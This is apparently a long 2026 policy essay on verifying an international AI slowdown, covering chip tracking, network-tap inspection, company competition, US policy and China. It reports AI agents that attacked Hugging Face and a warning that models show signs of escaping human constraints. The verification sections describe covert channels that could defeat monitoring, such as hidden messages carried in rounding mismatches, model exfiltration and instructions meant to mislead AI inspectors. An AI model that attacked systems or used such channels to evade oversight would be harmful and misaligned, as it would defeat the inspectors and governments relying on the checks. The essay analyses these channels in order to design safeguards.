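Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, starts with the last of these tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write parts of the plan, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which come from a handful of factories run by companies such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC. The factories would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check their shipments. The governments would also trace existing chips. Most of these are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect.

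The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Nobody has tried a search on this scale, so the figure is a forecast. In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That would be 1.5% of China's chips if China owned a sixth of the world's total.

The group calculates that a secret project of this kind would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A rough check supports this. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, which is 200 times as many as the secret project would have. If those research chips together could produce an intelligence explosion in a year, the secret project would take about 14 years, assuming the speed of progress scales with the square root of research compute. It would take about 40 years under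 the group's estimate elsewhere that ten times the compute makes an explosion five times as fast.

Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they improved threefold every year and the secret project could copy them all, after about five years its 500,000 chips would be as useful as 100 million were at the start. This is one reason Plan A would hold algorithms back while computing power grows. Even so, a dangerous project will eventually fit on hardware that a university could own, and inspectors will be unlikely to find it.

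The research that companies would publish under Plan A could also help a secret project. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which sets out the plan, one reader argued for limiting advanced research to people with security clearances, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter limits but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Whether the research is published or restricted, a government could still secretly run an algorithm that needs few chips.

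### From fingerprint to re-run

Once the chips are in known data centres, inspectors have to establish what they are doing. Cankaya's design would let an operator show this without revealing its models or its customers' data. It uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, and works as follows:

1. The operator connects its AI servers to the outside world only through tapped cables. Guards, cameras and radio sensors watch for other routes.
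2. Each tap calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, for every small group of data packets. Anyone with the original data can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from it or find different data with the same hash.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
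4. The operator stores the original traffic and records what each part of it was, such as a model's answer to a particular request. It can't alter the traffic later, because the inspectors already have the hashes.
5. The inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator enters the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre, which contains at least three separate computer systems. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the third.
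6. Each system checks the data against the hashes, runs the request again on the model the operator named, and compares the new output with the recorded one. It also checks that the model is on an approved list.
7. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases a minimal result, such as the list of hashes that passed.

An operator that can't produce matching data fails the check outright. If the outputs differ, or the systems disagree, an investigation follows.

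The re-run needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully, so each party would use a small, simple computer to control them. This computer passes on the request but withholds the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't repeat the answer the inspectors expect.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of requests broke the rules. If all requests were of similar size, the rule-breaking ones would use at most about 200 chips in a data centre with 200,000. Inspectors making 100 checks a day would reach 3,000 in a month.

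This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every violation in their sample. They can reliably tell which model ran, but they will find it harder to judge why someone ran it. Cankaya regards the use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to detect. AI inspectors could read the sampled requests, but a cheater might hide instructions in the text to mislead them. Inspectors could recheck old records with better software later, so a cheater would also have to fool programs that don't exist yet.

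### Why the outputs must match exactly

AI chips round their results after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together. These small differences sometimes change which word a model outputs next, so an honest re-run may not reproduce the original answer.

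If inspectors tolerated such mismatches, an operator could use them to hide messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information even after inspectors re-ran the request. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days.

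Developers can prevent the differences by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this reduces performance by about 5%, and DeepSeek reports a minimal reduction for a large commercial model. The reduction could be larger with the software that OpenAI or Anthropic use.

Cankaya proposes leaving the operator's software mostly unchanged and recording enough detail to reproduce the rounding. The operator would record the chip type, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model serves customers. A prototype that is not yet optimised for speed reproduces the rounding for a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

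The sealed facility could be small even if re-running requests were inefficient. Suppose it had 1% of the data centre's compute and each re-run used ten times as much compute as the original. It could still check one request in a thousand, and a cheater could expect to make only about a thousand forbidden requests before being caught.

An operator could still leak data through the timing of packets, so a device at the edge of the data centre would release them on a fixed schedule. Faked hardware failures could carry about one kilobit a day. Radio waves and power lines could carry more, and Cankaya aims to limit these channels to less than a few kilobits a second, not block them completely. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The sealed facility needs much stricter protection, because a few leaked bits could matter when the inspectors' computers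 are handling a rival's secrets.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility, but they are slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Proving only a random sample of requests is more practical. By Cankaya's calculation, 100 of a data centre's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028% of requests. A model a hundred times larger would need about 1,000 chips, if the computation needed continued to grow with model size as it did in tests on smaller models. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet shown how to make them reproduce an AI chip's rounding efficiently.

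### Why a training-to-inference ratio is too coarse

An agreement could avoid much of this machinery by limiting the share of compute each country uses for training. Cankaya expects such a measure to be too coarse to expose secret AI development, because it doesn't show which models a country is running or what they are used for.

This objection is serious because so much compute is involved. If China had 33 million H100-equivalents, as in the calculation above, an error of 1.5 percentage points in the ratio would hide as much compute as the entire secret project uses. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve in company audits would hide about two million H100-equivalents.

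A country could also meet the limit without slowing its research, because reinforcement learning and AI research agents run largely on inference. Counting only inference for outside customers would help at home, where an auditor can investigate those customers, but in a rival state the customer might be a state-owned company that passes the results back to the developer.

A ratio could still serve as an early test of cooperation, when neither country has much to gain from cheating. Inspectors would need less access than for checking individual requests, so the countries might agree to it more easily. But a limit meant to hold back a rival for years requires either evidence about individual jobs or data centres where training is impractical.

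### Data centres built only for inference

Training spreads a model across many chips, which constantly exchange large updates. Serving customers requires much less communication between groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between the groups and limit the speed of the remaining connections.

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that a group of 256 chips serving customers sends out about 96 megabytes a second. Nearly all of this is formatting around each token, so a more compact format might reduce it to 10 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day, even at one byte per parameter, and conventional training needs a new update at every step.

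Developers can train with less communication, though. They have trained a 72-billion-parameter model by compressing the updates 146-fold and exchanging them once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, sending updates would take about 45 minutes for every five minutes of computing, so training would take about ten times as long. With a limit of 100 megabytes a second, it would take about twice as long. The real slowdown might be greater, because the smaller model used 20 groups of chips and a frontier run would need many more.

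Periodically wiping the chips' memory would make this kind of training harder, since it would erase the progress each group had made between exchanges. Inspectors would fill the memory with random data, check that the chips could return it, and then reload an approved model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory but hours for storage drives. Keeping the drives outside the monitored area would avoid the longer wait.

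A data centre that can't train models could still help a secret project by generating reinforcement-learning rollouts or other training data for a hidden cluster, which would do the training. If the operator could then load the improved model back into the monitored data centre, the project would have far more computing power than the hidden chips provide. Checking models against the approved list would prevent the improved model from being loaded, but it wouldn't stop approved models from generating training data.

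### The six layers

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely separate ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. The layers cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The table combines their assessment with more recent work on taps and sensors.

| Layer | What it provides | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record of what each chip runs | Basic versions in common use; versions secure against states are designs | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
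| Network taps | Evidence that traffic matches declared work | Commercial taps exist; a tap that both sides can rely on is a design | Secret signals and traffic that misses the taps |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of how much work the chips did | Mostly a design; a small prototype tells training from inference | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to set up | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
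| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Ready to set up | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | In use for other agreements | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. Using several would make cheating much harder. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a cheater would escape all three only one time in eight. But the layers could fail together. For example, a state that frightened its engineers into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

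The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. States could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems and other teams try to break their solutions. An agreement will probably need both kinds of layer, because staff will have less to report as AI agents take over research.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

Taps on the traffic entering and leaving a data centre are cheap. Cankaya estimates the hardware cost at about $885,000 for a site with 200,000 chips, even allowing for 100 times as much traffic as customers' requests would produce. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The German stock exchange already uses 60 similar devices to record trading traffic. Taps inside the data centre would cost more, about 0.3% to 0.5% of the total for connections to storage and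 0.2% to 1.5% for connections between AI chips. These estimates cover only hardware, not the sealed facility, guards or inspectors.

Chips that communicate through copper wires are harder to monitor, because a simple glass splitter works only on optical fibre. Equipment for tapping copper would take at least a year to develop before manufacturing could begin. The problem is growing as manufacturers connect more chips by copper within each rack.

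Cankaya and colleagues say a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate the device for the data centre's edge. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a large site might need hundreds of gigabits. They expect specialised hardware to manage such speeds, but nobody has built the complete system.

The AI Futures Project expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Even if the technology were ready one year after Plan A's publication in July 2026, it would arrive after May 2027, Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. If the group's forecasts are right, an agreement would have to begin with cruder checks or with some chips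 switched off.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about those cruder checks. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside employees, questioned them and examined the hardware could already make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. The claim is plausible for a large run in a known data centre if the host government doesn't restrict inspectors' access, but less convincing for small experiments or research by AI agents.

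### Deciding what the evidence means

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a hardware fault or software bug could also produce a mismatch. If inspectors ran a million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, they would get a false alarm about once a day. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but a cheater could exploit inspectors who always blamed faults. Cankaya wants the countries to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would end in a clear finding, but leaves the details open.

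The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has a larger gap of this kind, because it explains how countries would watch each other and destroy each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators consider it dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a joint ban. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are meant to settle disputes without relying on raw power. It also argues that the countries probably couldn't agree on a procedure, since each would object to a tie-breaking vote that might favour the other.

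One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if countries handled each dispute as it arose. This is a reasonable defence of the deal once it exists, but it doesn't answer the essay's point that governments may refuse to put their economies at risk without knowing how they would settle disputes. Friedman similarly objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes the political change it depends on.

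Another criticism is that Plan A can verify what chips do but not how officials behave. Its own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to companies, officials who approve risky models because they want them to succeed, and a leader who races ahead and dares others to respond. In these cases the monitoring works, but people ignore or explain away the results. The threat of losing its data centres gives each country a reason to comply, but it works best against deliberate, obvious cheating and does little about an official who sincerely misreads ambiguous evidence. Some critics want officials to commit to standards such as reporting embarrassing findings and correcting their mistakes. Such promises would be hard to enforce, so fixed deadlines for investigating alarms and publishing the results would probably help more.

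Monitoring could also give governments new power over their own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that taps could let governments read almost everything people do with AI. Under Plan A, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would be guaranteed to handle consumers' requests without companies keeping a record. The plan's author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be a greater danger under most alternatives. Cankaya's design sends only hashes abroad, which protects customers from foreign inspectors. It protects them less from their own government, which could order the operator to hand over the original data it has to keep.

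## Competition between companies, US policy and China

Companies and governments have to agree to a slowdown before inspectors can check it. Many AI executives now say publicly that development should slow, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and governments face the same problem with each other.

### The incentive to keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The table gives invented scores for two companies, where a higher score means a better combined result for profit and safety.

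| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A continues** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

In a simple model, companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or continue. If B slows, A scores 5 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B, so they both continue and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by slowing. Agreement is harder with more companies, since a single holdout can take the others' customers.

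The commercial stakes are very large. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

If a company's leaders took those risks seriously enough to think that racing ahead alone would probably end in disaster, the 5 might fall to 2. Two such companies would each prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and would mainly need assurance that the other was doing so.

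### What verified disclosure changes

Verified reports of compute use would provide that assurance. They would help even if the original scores are right, because companies make the choice repeatedly. Suppose that a company that finds its rival cheating goes back to racing permanently. The cheater scores 5 instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and 1 instead of 3 afterwards. With these numbers, a company benefits from cheating only if there is less than a 50% chance that the contest will still be undecided when its rival finds out.

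Without disclosure, a rival might never find out about cheating. A report every two weeks would usually reveal large-scale cheating early, but this might not be enough late in a takeoff, when a few weeks' lead could decide the competition. Small-scale cheating could also fall within the audit's margin of error.

Disclosure doesn't reduce the reward for continuing alone, and it doesn't deal with a company that refuses to report. The only punishment in this example is a return to racing, which also hurts the company that imposes it. An honest report could even speed up the race if it revealed a competitor's research push. The AI Futures Project thinks risk assessments trusted by all the companies could let them slow down step by step, each matching the others, but it calls this very fragile because any one of them could restart the race. A law that penalized continuing would change the scores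 directly.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, argues that every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow everyone together do not exist yet. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

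The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of slowing later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

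The letter had unusually senior supporters, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who all signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

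Two events that summer led up to the letter. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, and it became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Altman said OpenAI had paused its own training because of the attack.

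Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to its opening, which presents AI as a great opportunity with an uncertain outcome, when many experts see a substantial chance that it will destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger was and when to act. Because the wording is also vague, a signature doesn't show support for any particular cap, tax or delay.

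### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow down now. He said AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents pursued a goal with what he saw as fanatical devotion. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

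He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
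2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't limit the speed of research but would help outsiders check whether a company kept to a limit. The other two steps are appeals to competitors and governments.

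Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI could act without waiting for one. He added that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI also postponed its stock-market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Musk agreed that development should slow. IFP lists Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among those who have said they would support managing the pace.

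### What companies had done by December

At the end of September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It creates no legal duties and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

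Anthropic kept its September promise: METR's staff began working inside the company in October and published findings in November. It has done less to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced further voluntary steps and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

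One of the voluntary steps is an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Under an assumption he considers optimistic, six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

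*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had also delayed some training. Lifland's modelling suggests that such a delay achieves little while other research continues.

These measures are small compared with the acceleration they are meant to counter. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's appeals for a slowdown. This looks like hypocrisy, but in the table above, a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down and didn't expect them to would behave the same way.

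Companies have not agreed on a common limit either. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the frontier developers will find it very hard to agree on any of them.

### The US government's position

Officially, the United States relies on voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create any licensing requirement.

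The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. To comply with the export controls, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. Nolan reports that officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and that OpenAI delayed its full release and offered it in restricted tiers. In October, Lawfare described the outcome as a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

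These events show that the government can hold back a finished model within days and without a new law, but not that it could limit research. A company may still be able to use a suspended model internally to develop the next one, in which case the model would speed up research without earning anything from customers. A customer minimum would instead slow research while letting models earn money from customers.

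Trump's statements have varied. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, at the signing of the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and the same day he promised not to "stifle" the technology. In October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Voluntary audits would be compatible with that last statement, but a binding cap on research compute would be hard to reconcile with it.

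### Which proposals need Congress

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. It accepts that some of its proposals, including any new agency that could force companies to accept audits, may need approval from Congress. It also mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over industry for national defence, as a possible way to limit the supply of compute. Courts might reject this use of the Act, and a later president could reverse it.

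Only Congress could tax research compute or the use of AI. Lasting compute minimums with penalties would probably need a law too. IFP wants Congress to require transparency about automated AI research, with incident reports and whistleblower protections, and to fund the testing centre CAISI. It thinks the administration could do other preparatory work itself, such as writing guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and dividing responsibilities between agencies.

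A federal law could also weaken state rules through preemption, in which Congress stops states from passing or enforcing their own laws on a subject. California's proposed cap on research compute could be among the rules blocked. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill. Amodei wrote in the November essay, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

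### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a private deal to cap research or delay models is legally risky. Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver. Constantin (2026) adds in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one, so an American waiver might not be enough.

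Within about ten days of Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit doesn't establish that public statements of support amount to an agreement, but it may make company lawyers more cautious.

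Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the demand for a waiver a ruse and suggest a different structure for safety talks between companies. Altman's position also implies that companies can do much without a waiver. A company can hire evaluators, publish its compute split or adopt a waiting period on its own, and its rivals can decide separately to copy it. Publishing such figures would be legally safer than exchanging them privately, since antitrust authorities can treat the sharing of sensitive business data between competitors as a sign of collusion.

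Antitrust law matters most for the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies would agree on limits with each other. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not need such an agreement.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies design these rules at all. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way.

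His most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the law requires it. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work to apply for jobs at the company they are judging. If they earn the same, he thinks somebody with money invested in Anthropic will probably be paying them. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop a huge accounting fraud. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

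METR disputed one of Anthropic's conclusions in its November review, which is some evidence against the expectation that evaluators will simply agree with their hosts. But METR still has no authority to make Anthropic change anything. The law Amodei has called for, which would require evaluators, would partly address that problem, depending on who appoints and pays them.

A related objection is that safety rules protect big companies from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers can't enter the market. The objection is fair for compulsory testing before release, which costs small developers proportionally more and could shut out open-weight models. It applies less well to a cap on research compute that exempts small companies, because it slows the leaders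 and lets others catch up.

### Whether China would catch up

The most common argument in Washington against slowing down is that China wouldn't slow down too. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months in early August 2026, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies learn partly from American models through distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and use algorithms discovered in the United States, so they would have less to copy if American progress stopped. If that halved China's speed, for example, a six-month lead would last a year.

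On this view, slowing down at home also slows China, and a partial slowdown would use up the US lead more slowly than a halt. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so slowing down while they improve security might even leave the United States with a larger lead when superhuman models arrive.

The group's estimate of a year may be too long. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models American companies sell. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up takes one and a half to three times as long as the existing lead, so a three-month lead would take four and a half to nine months to close. The true lead is probably longer because American companies have unreleased models, but Chinese companies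 can't distil models they have no access to, so that part of the lead also gives them less to lose from a halt.

The group replies that the United States could speed up again if China seemed about to take over. The government would have to notice in time. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development, which suggests they may not yet be able to give reliable warning. Speeding up again would also bring the dangers of rapid catch-up, at a time when the United States felt it was losing.

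Amodei shares some of the critics' fear and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine talks with continued export controls on chips. Mowshowitz supports the chip-control bills MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. IFP also wants to lengthen the lead, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, measures against distillation, and better protection for models. It has not decided whether slowing down will be necessary. For now, it recommends only policies that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless and that don't put more cautious countries at a disadvantage.

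### What China has said

Chinese officials have begun to discuss the same dangers. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

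Chinese standards and warnings weaken the claim that China's leaders don't take the danger seriously, but they are not an offer to slow down. China could adopt strict safety laws while expanding its research as fast as it can. During a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP wants the two governments' existing dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

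ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would be a small strategic loss.

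The comparison with arms control is imperfect because two countries with roughly equal arsenals can freeze them and remain equal, while a speed limit that applied equally to the US and China would tend to preserve the American lead. Export controls imposed at the same time would widen that lead. China might therefore want access to chips in return for accepting a limit, but Amodei and IFP both want to deny it those chips.

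## Whether the time gained is used: tests and evidence so far

An agreement to slow down, at home or with China, would only gain time. To show that the slowdown was worthwhile, supporters would need evidence that capabilities grew more slowly than forecasters had predicted before it began, that people completed protective work that would otherwise have come too late, and that developers outside the agreement stayed far enough behind that they didn't use up the time gained. Researchers already publish measures for each of these, but nobody has used them to judge a slowdown, because no frontier company has yet slowed its research much.

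### Growth below a forecast

METR's time horizons could show whether capabilities had slowed. In November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours. The standard growth equation predicts that a cap cutting the research share from 64% to 20% would slow progress by a factor of 1.8. Horizons would then reach about 97 hours after a year, assuming they keep pace with software progress. After six months, they would be 86 hours without the cap and 51 hours with it, a difference that measurement error could easily hide.

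The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that an average gap of eight points between open and closed models corresponded to four months of progress, so the frontier was gaining about two points a month. A year of unrestricted progress at that rate would add about 24 points, and a year at half that rate would add about 12.

Unless someone publishes the forecast before the slowdown starts, supporters could call almost any result a success. But the forecast may be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. A government that had begun a cap that summer and relied on the earlier trend might have concluded that the cap had failed, even if growth would have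 been faster without it. Several independent forecasts, each giving a range for growth with the cap and a range without it, would reduce this problem.

To make the results harder to manipulate, the AI Futures Project suggests adding private benchmarks to such an index and giving more weight to risky abilities, such as automating AI research.

### The lag of open-weight models

Slowing the leading American companies does little for defenders if an open-weight model, which anyone can download, reaches the same ability as soon as it would have anyway. A rough measure of this is the general lag of open-weight models behind the frontier, which estimates on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

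Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more for repairing software. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It trusts the network result less, because it has fewer network simulations and can't always tell why a model gets stuck.

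Other testers got somewhat different results. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimated the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. A difference of a month or two between groups' estimates is therefore weak evidence that rivals are catching up.

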